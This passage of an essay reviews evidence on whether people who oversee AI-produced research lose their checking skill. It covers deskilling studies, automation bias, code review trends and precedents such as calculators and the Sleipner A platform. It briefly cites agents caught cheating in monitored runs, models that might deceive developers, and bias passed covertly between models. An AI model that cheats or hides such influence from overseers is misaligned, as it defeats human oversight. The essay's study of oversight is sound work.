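Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. They used the original reviewers' ratings to label 458 proposals as weak and 641 as sound. Twelve models then judged whether each proposal's planned experiments could test its hypothesis.

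With ordinary instructions, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals on average. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything not clearly strong, the models rejected far more of the weak proposals but also most of the good ones.

| Instructions | Weak proposals rejected (detection rate) | Sound proposals rejected (false-alarm rate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 8.2% | 17.8 points |
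| Strict | 80.1% | 63.8% | 16.3 points |

The difference between the two rates hardly changed, so the strict instructions made the models harsher but no better at telling weak work from sound work. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under those instructions. The original reviewers had seen full papers with results, so their ratings are an imperfect standard for judging a plan. But the models also approved 64.8% of the weak proposals in a subset that machine-learning researchers had judged from the plans alone.

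These models are older than those in *TasteVal*, and newer ones may do better. Before a company lets an automated checker decide which work a person reads, it should test the checker on a mix of sound work and work with planted errors, measuring how often it catches the errors and how often it wrongly flags sound work.

### Learning to judge from past decisions

General-purpose models may judge poorly because nobody has trained them for it. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on past editorial decisions in eight fields. Each example paired a short description of a study's question and theory with the rank of the journal that published it, on a four-tier scale. The descriptions left out methods and results, and the models did no research.

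Gong and colleagues also asked people to judge 120 recent studies in management research from the same kind of description. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| Judge | Share placed in the correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

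The majority votes exclude ties. The small model was trained on 4,479 examples. The editors presumably had far more research experience than the junior researchers, but they did no better once Gong and colleagues matched the panel sizes. Neither career stage nor familiarity with a topic predicted accuracy.

This result supports one part of the argument that judgement comes from doing the work, the claim that judgement relies on tacit knowledge, because written criteria helped little. The general-purpose models had a detailed list of what experts look for and still scored near chance. A model trained to reason its way to an answer reached 40.3%, well below the models that only learned from examples. But the result counts against the further claim that only practice can supply such knowledge. The models trained on examples learned it from the recorded verdicts of others, as the GPT-4.1 that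 Wen and colleagues trained did from experimental results.

How much this helps an overseer depends on what the models learned. A journal's standing is only a rough sign of quality, so the models may have learned which topics and theories prestigious journals tend to publish. Editors' verdicts, like the preferences in *TASTE*, can be consistent but wrong. The models also judged only ideas and were never asked to find errors in finished studies. People might not be able to learn from thousands of labels without explanations, as a model can.

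An overseer could still train her judgement by assessing many past proposals and then looking up what happened to them, though the examples would have to be recent. When Gong and colleagues trained one of their models on decisions from 2015 to 2020, it got 46.7% of the new studies right, compared with 58.3% when trained on more recent decisions. The older standards led it to call too many studies exceptional.

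Alignment research has a shorter record to learn from, and for its hardest questions the record contains opinions about who was right but few outcomes. An overseer could practise on past experiments with measured results, but nobody can yet check an argument about how a future model might deceive its developers.

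## What happens to checking when AI takes over the work

Studies of people who work with AI are better evidence than the trials of judging research on whether people get worse at checking work when they stop doing it, but these studies mix several effects. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, where an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, where a novice never gets good. Automation bias is a third effect, where a person can keep all her skill but still go along with the AI.

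### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant capable of writing correct code for both programs.

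Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and understanding of concepts rather than code writing, because people need those skills to supervise AI-written code. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, reports that the developers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points instead of 17. The AI group had not been significantly faster on the earlier task, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

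The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This fits the argument that people learn how things fail by doing them, but the breakdown by question type was exploratory and not part of their preregistered plan.

From screen recordings, they sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

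| How the developers used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by delegating | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
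| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the developers who had no AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or able developers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. Still, the bottom row should worry overseers. Those four developers relied on the AI to find and fix the errors, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest. An overseer who has one agent check another's work without following the reasoning is doing something similar.

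A company that told busy staff to do research by hand for practice could expect some of them to use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it, even after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and watch screen recordings.

This trial measures never-skilling, since nobody in it had any knowledge of Trio to lose. It is still relevant to experienced overseers, who constantly meet methods that are new to them. The developers without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience, including seven or more years. Even an experienced overseer may therefore not learn a new method if agents do all the work with it.

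Other trials had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In both trials, the people who asked for explanations did well, but they had chosen to ask, so asking may not be what helped them.

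### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments that together recruited 1,222 people. In the first two, participants worked on a series of fraction problems. Some had a chatbot in a sidebar that already had each answer, so they could get it by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem.

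| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

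Results again varied with how people used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% among people who never had AI. The three kinds of user had started out about equally good, so ability is a less likely explanation than in the Trio trial, but their motivation may still have differed.

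Unlike the Trio trial, this one tested a skill that people already had, since adults learned fractions at school. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so a likelier explanation is that working alone felt slow after instant answers. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar. Participants were paid the same whether or not they got the problems right, and they were tested immediately, so the effect might have gone by the next morning.

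A loss of persistence would still matter for oversight if it lasted. Finding the flaw in an 800-hour project by AI agents can take days of following leads that go nowhere, and a reviewer used to instant answers might stop looking too soon. A day of doing research by hand might rebuild her patience even if she learned nothing new. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Doctors after AI arrives

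Evidence about experts comes mainly from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

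Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. A fall of six points among such experienced doctors looks like strong evidence of deskilling, and it has the advantage of measuring how well people find something that matters.

However, AI was not the only difference between the two periods that Budzyń and colleagues compared. The later patients were somewhat younger, and doctors had referred them for different reasons. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for referral was missing for 37% of patients. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations. The study had no centres that never received AI, which could have shown whether detection fell that winter anyway.

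Even if AI caused the fall, lost skill may not be the reason. A doctor used to AI pointing things out may look less carefully when it is off, even though she could still find just as many adenomas if she tried. One way to test this would be to have the same doctors search recordings of known cases before and after they start using AI, knowing each time that they won't have its help.

According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, and concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that happens to have an unusually high rate in one period will probably have a more ordinary rate in the next, whether or not it introduces AI.

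The centres switched the AI on or off by the day, so after its introduction the doctors still did about 47% of the procedures in the study without it. That is far more practice than a regime of one day a week would give them. If the fall was lost skill, even this much practice didn't prevent it, which weakens the case for practice regimes. I find lapsed attention a more plausible cause over only three months, but in that case we can learn little about skill from the study.

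A later trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

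| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors appeared to do better after AI, but that difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each procedure. The three who had found the fewest polyps before AI did only 56 of the group's 476 procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, with a fall to about 23% still within the range of uncertainty. Another limitation is that the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, which would make them unlikely to lose skill by using it.

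The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a "reassuring signal", so the evidence on experts is mixed. This evidence also concerns a visual search that doctors repeat many times a week, whereas an overseer of alignment research may see a given kind of flaw once a year.

### Going along with wrong answers

Some research cited as evidence of declining oversight doesn't measure a decline in anyone's ability. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them related to AI safety. Participants judged, for example, whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Some worked unaided, while others saw up to three possible answers from the AI model Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Shi and colleagues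 took the most common answer among three people as the group's verdict.

Of the questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, groups without help answered 36.7% correctly, compared with 20.6% for groups given Sonnet's suggestions. A different kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers, led to a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The overall scores don't show this. Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Unaided groups answered 127 of those correctly, while groups with Sonnet's suggestions answered only about 71. But the groups with suggestions also correctly answered about 48 more of the questions that Sonnet got right, so total accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. A company that tracked only its reviewers' average accuracy would miss that the number of useful corrections had fallen by almost half.

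This is deference to the AI rather than a decline in skill. People answered each set of questions either with the AI's help or without it, and Shi and colleagues never tested whether anyone's unaided judgement got worse over time. The groups with help moved towards the AI's answer both when it was right and when it was wrong, as people who trust it would. Shi and colleagues also caution that they cannot confirm random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Having people do more research by hand would not obviously help, because the participants could evidently do better without the AI's suggestions.

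People often missed the right answer even when it was among Sonnet's suggestions. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. On questions about whether a model was lying, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't just following it. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing rationale, which is what Wentworth fears about alignment proposals.

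The unaided judgements were also valuable because people's mistakes overlapped less with those of either model than the two models' mistakes overlapped with each other. An independent human opinion therefore added something that a second AI did not. This had little to do with expertise, since the participants were paid online workers. Shi and colleagues suggest preserving that independent opinion by asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. They also point to earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw its evidence but not its verdict. Either change would take much less effort than a practice regime.

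*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan says.

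Where companies train models on human feedback, oversight mistakes could compound. A tired overseer who has lost no skill may still approve a bad action, the approval becomes training data, and the next model is more likely to do the same thing.

Much of what Mitchell and colleagues describe is really overload or automation bias, so their remedies include deliberate pauses in the agent's work, training to recognise fatigue, and rotating people before their attention fades. They also recommend preserving people's skill in the subject, but their position paper reports no new measurements, so a company can't use it to decide how much effort to put into practice and how much into shorter shifts.

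### What people at AI companies report

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so most were still checking a lot of what Claude did.

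Some Anthropic employees worried that they were losing the ability to check Claude's work. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade when people overuse it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision." One employee said that losing the ability to use AI safely for the tasks mattered much more than losing the ability to do them alone.

The interviews describe how the loss might happen. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and learns how the system works. If she uses Claude, it goes straight to the problem and she doesn't learn this. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions from memory, but now has to ask the AI.

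A few engineers had already started doing something like practice on their own. One occasionally solves a problem without Claude, even when Claude could easily do it, because "it helps me keep myself sharp". This is the easiest form of practice to start, since nobody has to organise it, but it depends on busy people keeping it up, and no one has measured whether it works.

Others at Anthropic thought the worry was misplaced, for several reasons:

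- One was sure of getting worse at software engineering but expected the skills to return if they were ever needed.
- Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well.
- A third said that talk of "getting rusty" assumes that coding will someday go back to how it was before AI.
- A fourth thought that testing ideas faster with Claude had sped up learning in some areas.

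The objection about going back to old ways of coding is a good answer to fears about careers, but not to the worry about supervision. If an engineer needs hand-coding skill to spot a dangerous suggestion, she needs it even if nobody writes code by hand again. A security engineer described Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior engineer might. Anthropic concludes that only users with judgement and experience could recognise the problem.

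If lost skills would come back with retraining, a company could let its overseers stop practising and retrain them when it needed to. But an overseer whose checking has got worse may not notice, because she is unaware of the errors she misses. She would need regular tests to know when to start retraining.

The interviews are also relevant to Collins and Evans's idea that people can learn to judge a field by talking with those who work in it. One employee asks more questions than before but takes 80 to 90% of them to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but admitted that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together. If these conversations do stop, overseers who no longer do research will also lose their other way of keeping up with the field.

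These are respondents' impressions, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skill. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Responses were not anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The survey also predates much more capable models.

More recent remarks suggest that some researchers have moved further from the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote 2026 remarks by two OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam, who warned that researchers were losing the ability and the will to own their work, added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of Astra, OpenAI's model, read what another had produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. At Anthropic, Boris Cherny, who created its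 coding tool Claude Code, said the company was moving towards a stage where hundreds or thousands of agents run and people step in only in exceptional cases.

Two researchers' posts suggest that overseers in some teams at OpenAI are losing the practice they used to get by doing their jobs, though the posts can't show how most of the company works. People in Anthropic's 2025 survey had to fix so much of Claude's work that they could still stay in practice without trying. Someone who no longer opens the code would have to set aside time to practice.

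### More code and fewer comments per line

Researchers can use published code to measure attention instead of asking people about it. In open-source projects, a developer submits a change, and other people can review it and comment on particular lines before it becomes part of the software. Bodkin and colleagues studied such changes in AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. They found no traces of AI use in early 2024, but by the end they found them in 17% of changes. That figure is a minimum, since AI often leaves no trace.

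By June 2026, the number of human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. But the share of changes with no sign of AI use that got at least one human review stayed near 80%.

Simple arithmetic suggests that comments per line fell because reviewers are overloaded, not because they are losing the ability or the will to review. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or about 2.8 times as much. If the total amount of code grew at that rate and comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level, reviewers would be writing about 1.3 times as many comments as before. This is a rough estimate, because the growth figure is a median across contributors and the comment figure pools all the changes. On this reading, reviewers are working at least as hard as they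 used to but can't keep up with the growth in code.

Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed errors, either. AI may write longer code with less to discuss, and automated checkers may catch the small mistakes that people used to comment on. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline only as a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention, and as a reason to investigate further. To learn whether reviewers catch fewer errors, someone would have to plant errors in the code and count how many reviewers find.

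The least-reviewed code came from what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, accounts that use automation tools to submit 300 or more changes in a quarter. By the end of the study period, humans reviewed under 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. If research by AI agents goes the same way, humans will never review most of it, however well they have kept up the skills to do so.

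### The study that nobody has done

None of this research tracks over time how well experienced alignment researchers find errors. The randomized trials lasted about an hour or less and involved people learning a software library or doing school exercises. The colonoscopy studies followed experts for months, but their skill is very different from checking alignment research. The evidence from AI companies concerns the right people but does not test their ability.

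A company could begin by comparing staff who already do some work without AI with colleagues who don't, though people who choose to practise might find more errors anyway. A better study would randomly assign experienced overseers to spend, say, one day a week either doing research without AI or doing extra reviewing. Every few months, both groups would look for planted errors in research they hadn't seen before, with enough time and without seeing an AI's verdict.

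The study would not have to be enormous. Suppose that after a year the overseers who practised caught 75% of the planted errors and the others caught 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 325 attempts to find an error in each group, or about 17 people facing 20 errors each. The real number would be higher, because some people are better at finding errors than others, and almost everybody may miss the same hard error. In a field with perhaps 600 full-time researchers, several companies would probably have to run the study together.

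## Past skills that were allowed to lapse

No company has run that study yet, but people have long handed skills over to machines, and opponents of practice regimes can point to many cases that ended well. Clerks used to add columns of figures by hand, engineers multiplied with slide rules, and programmers wrote assembly language. Few people do any of these things now, and little seems to have gone wrong.

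Someone could have argued for continued practice in each case. A slide rule gives about three digits and no decimal point, so engineers had to estimate roughly whether the answer should be 3.4, 34 or 340. Estimating protected them against gross mistakes, but electronic calculators removed the need to do it. If firms in 1980 had made their engineers spend every Friday using slide rules to preserve the habit, they would have lost a fifth of their engineers' working time, and most would have gained very little.

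Programmers have let skills lapse several times. In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, a software engineer at a large technology company accepts that by the time engineers were writing in Python, the lessons of assembly were "safely obsolete". The engineer also thinks AI may improve fast enough to make the present loss of coding skill harmless. But in a recent coding test, after more than ten years of programming, the engineer couldn't build a tree, a standard way of organising data, in Java, despite still being able to explain and even teach the solution. This is one person's story, and the test did not show whether the engineer had also become worse at spotting other people's bugs.

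### Calculators in schools

The best evidence on any of these skills comes from schools. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) summarises two meta-analyses. Hembree and Dessart pooled the results of 79 studies in 1986, and Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. Both compared pupils who had used calculators in lessons with pupils who hadn't, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.14 standard deviations would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

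| What researchers measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, without a calculator in the test | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, with a calculator in the test | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The first row matters most here, because it shows what pupils could still do once they no longer had the tool. They did about as well as pupils who had never used it. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, the doctoral thesis that came before the 2003 paper, even found that low-ability pupils got better at paper-and-pencil work. (Dessart supervised the thesis, so the two meta-analyses are not entirely independent.)

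However, the results in Ellington's thesis come from adding calculators to traditional teaching, so these pupils presumably kept learning written methods. They were more like overseers who use AI and keep practising than overseers who have stopped.

Children in the Calculator-Aware Number project had calculators throughout their time at English primary schools. Their teachers also taught them to calculate mentally by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. A follow-up study found that these children were more fluent in arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less often.

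Younger children sometimes did worse with calculators. Across seven studies of grade 4 pupils, aged nine or ten, Hembree and Dessart found that calculators lowered calculation scores by 0.15 standard deviations. One bad result among many grades could be chance, but an analysis of international tests from 2007 found something similar. In Year 5, the same age, pupils in countries with unrestricted calculator use scored lower than those in countries that restricted or banned calculators. By Year 9, pupils with unrestricted use scored higher than those in countries with bans, though the countries also differ in many other ways. If the pattern is real, it looks like never-skilling, since a calculator would do more harm to a child who is still learning division than to a teenager who already knows it. A laboratory might therefore ask new staff to do more research by hand than experienced staff.

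Most of the studies tested pupils straight after the lessons, and Hodgen and colleagues say too few tested them again later to show whether the skills lasted. We therefore can't learn much from the meta-analyses about an adult who last did long division twenty years ago.

### Noticing a wrong answer

An overseer has to notice when her tool is wrong, and the school studies did not test this skill. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American undergraduates an on-screen calculator programmed to make mistakes on certain problems. They counted a student as suspicious if she re-entered the calculation or overrode the calculator with the right answer. The percentages below come from two experiments and cover only students who used the calculator for the problem in question.

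| Problem | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Students who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 21% |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 61% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% |

A rough estimate rules out 1,240, because ten times 1,240 is far more than 6,766. Yet 85% of the students who used the calculator for that division showed no suspicion. In a third experiment, LaCour and colleagues offered good performers a chance to win a gift card. The students did better on a maths test but were no more suspicious of the calculator overall.

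Students who scored higher on that test were more likely to notice the errors, although they used the calculator as much as the other students did. The test mostly required them to solve problems themselves, so this is some evidence that production skill helps people check a machine. As with the basketball players, the difference could reflect talent instead of practice.

Students also noticed large errors more often when the problem was about everyday life. They were more likely to question an answer of 114 if it was supposed to be the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942 than if it was just the result of a subtraction. An overseer might likewise spot errors more easily if agents had to explain what their numbers would mean in practice.

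People have kept only some of their ability to estimate since they began using calculators. They would often miss a calculator's errors, but this does little harm because calculators hardly ever make them. Calculators are therefore a poor precedent for AI research, where the overseer has to judge whether the tool is reliable.

### Why these lapses did little harm

Five conditions made it fairly safe for most people to give up the skills that calculators and compilers replaced. Compilers are programs that translate a programming language into instructions for the processor.

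| Condition | Calculators | Compilers |
|---|---|---|
| The task has an exact answer | 6,766 ÷ 12 has one right answer | The rules of the language say what a program should do |
| The tool's errors are rare and known | Most errors come from mistyped numbers or the wrong procedure | Bugs exist, but many users meet the same ones and report them |
| An independent check exists | Use another calculator, or pencil and paper | Run the program, or try another compiler |
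| People can still estimate roughly | Partly | Programmers can tell if a program crashes or runs far too slowly |
| Some people keep the full skill | Many people can still do arithmetic by hand | Compiler developers and security researchers still read assembly |

Some questions in alignment research have exact answers. Anthropic's weak-supervisor project produced a score that anyone with the data and code can recalculate. But there is no comparable test for whether a new model would deceive its users. Even a calculated result can be a weak test. Bisht and colleagues point out that in the search for new materials, a simulation measures only indirectly whether a material would be stable.

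The errors of AI agents are neither rare nor well known. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of agent runs. A calculator with that error rate would have a 91% chance of getting at least one of 100 sums wrong. The errors also change with each new model. Programmers had years to learn a particular compiler's faults, but an overseer may get a new kind of agent every few months.

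An independent check is possible where an experiment can settle the question, for example by running the winning method again on fresh data. Asking a second AI is a weaker check than using a second calculator. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model picked up another's bias by training only on number sequences the other had generated. Nobody could have seen the bias in any single sequence. Two models with a shared ancestry could therefore agree on a wrong answer for reasons an overseer can't find by reading their output.

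Rough estimation is harder to assess. The active researchers whom Wen and colleagues tested could not predict which of two ideas would work, so on that task they had no useful skill to lose. Estimates may still help an overseer find errors. For example, someone who has trained many models will know roughly how much scores vary from run to run, and may be suspicious of a gain smaller than that.

The last condition depends partly on the size of the field. If 1% of several million programmers can still read assembly, tens of thousands of people have the skill. The same share of the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025 is six people, and some of them may work for competing companies. Alignment research can't rely on enthusiasts who happen to keep up their research skills, so somebody would have to pay people to do it.

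By these standards, a laboratory could safely let some research skills lapse. Writing the code to train and score a small model is much like writing assembly, because other people can run the code and many programmers outside the field could take over. Deciding what an honesty test implies about a much more capable model does badly on nearly all of the conditions. If overseers spent their practice time writing code by hand, they would therefore be preserving the skill they could most easily do without.

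### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform called Sleipner A sank in a fjord near Stavanger. Norwegian Contractors, which was building the base for the oil company Statoil, was lowering it into the water to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall cracked. Water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the structure broke up as it sank. All 22 people on board escaped. The total loss was about $700 million.

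*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains what went wrong. (This is the structural engineer Michael Collins, not the sociologist Harry Collins.) The base was a cluster of 24 large concrete cells. Most of their outer walls were round, and where the cells met, they left small triangular spaces called tricells, which filled with seawater. The tricell walls had to hold back the full pressure of the sea, and one failed when the water stood about 65 metres above it. It needed to withstand 70 metres of water, or 105 with a normal safety margin.

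The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into many small blocks and calculates the forces on each. The blocks in the tricell walls were too few and too distorted, so the program underestimated the shear, the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. The calculated shear was 47% too low, according to a summary of the investigation by the research institute SINTEF. In a separate calculation, the designers then overestimated how much shear the wall could resist.

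Engineers did check the design by hand, but they relied partly on software to choose where to look. It went through several thousand places in the structure under several hundred load combinations and picked out the critical ones for them to examine. Because of the two errors, it never picked out the ends of the tricell walls. Formal quality checks also missed the problem. An overseer who reads only work that an automated checker has flagged is in the same position as those engineers.

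A simple calculation would have exposed the first error. If water presses evenly on a wall, each end carries half the load, so the shear at each end (for every metre of height) is

*V* = *p* × *L* / 2

where *p* is the water pressure and *L* is the distance between the supports. At a depth of 70 metres, seawater presses with about 700 kilonewtons on each square metre. If the supports were 4 metres apart (a round number for illustration), each end would carry about 1,400 kilonewtons per metre of height. An analysis that was 47% too low would give about 740. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise from an engineering association, recommends estimating the forces in this wall by hand where possible. Some of them depend on how flexible the neighbouring concrete is, so they still require a computer.

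The hand calculation might not have saved the platform by itself. American design rules, which had influenced the Norwegian ones, predicted that the wall would fail at 120 metres, more than the required 105. If that prediction assumed the correct load, an engineer who calculated the shear by hand and then followed those rules would still have approved the wall. But she would also have seen that her figure for the shear was almost twice the computer's, which is a good reason to find out why.

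Collins and colleagues conclude that engineers should always do such calculations, both to check the computer and to understand the design better. Supporters of practice regimes can fairly cite this advice, but opponents can reply that better software would also have revealed the problem. A program developed at the University of Toronto predicted failure at 62 metres on its first run; the actual figure was 65. SINTEF, using different software, also calculated much higher forces than the designers had. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997) recommends both more teaching of basic structural mechanics and automatic warnings in commercial software.

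Sleipner A is a poor example of a lost skill, though, because the engineers could still calculate by hand. Statoil could lose perhaps $1 million in income for every day without gas, and correcting the software would take a long time. So, according to Collins and colleagues, the engineers designed the replacement with the slide-rule-era methods they had used for the first such platforms twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, they had finished the design and built most of the structure. Its deck was in place by 29 April 1993, twenty months after the accident.

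The case therefore supports two policies. The company needed regular independent checks, even simple ones, in places the software had not selected, to catch the original error. To recover, it also needed people who could still do the whole job without the software it no longer trusted. An AI laboratory that discovered a serious flaw in its agents' research would need such people too, and it might not have twenty months to find them.

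### How obvious the error was

After the accident, a professor of marine engineering said that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the calculations were wrong. But Wackers (2004), who interviewed the engineers and read the companies' internal reports, argues in *Resonating Cultures* that the mistake looked obvious only once people knew the platform had sunk. For example, a senior engineer at Norwegian Contractors recognised the danger in the tricell corners when he saw the drawings, but by then he was looking for the cause of a leak.

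Wackers says there was "no error". That seems too strong, since a calculated force of about half the true one is an error by any ordinary standard. But his account of how the error got through makes it harder to blame a lack of skill. Reviewers had criticised the distorted blocks in the computer model. No rule banned such blocks completely, so experienced engineers judged them case by case, removing some and keeping others that later turned out to matter. These engineers could do the work themselves and still made the wrong decision about the warning.

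Wackers also shows why the investigators preferred a simple explanation. Statoil wanted to reuse most of the design, so it needed to find a specific mistake it could correct. Lawyers had reasons to focus on Norwegian Contractors, because only its parent company could afford to pay a large claim. Wackers also describes the replacement differently from Collins and colleagues. In his account, it basically followed the original design, with thicker walls, and engineers checked the computer analysis with manual calculations.

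One could test the professor's claim by giving engineering students the plans and calculations for several platforms, including Sleipner A under another name, and asking which ones are unsafe. A seeded error in AI research tests reviewers in the same way, because they have to find it before they know that anything has gone wrong.

### Navigating by the stars

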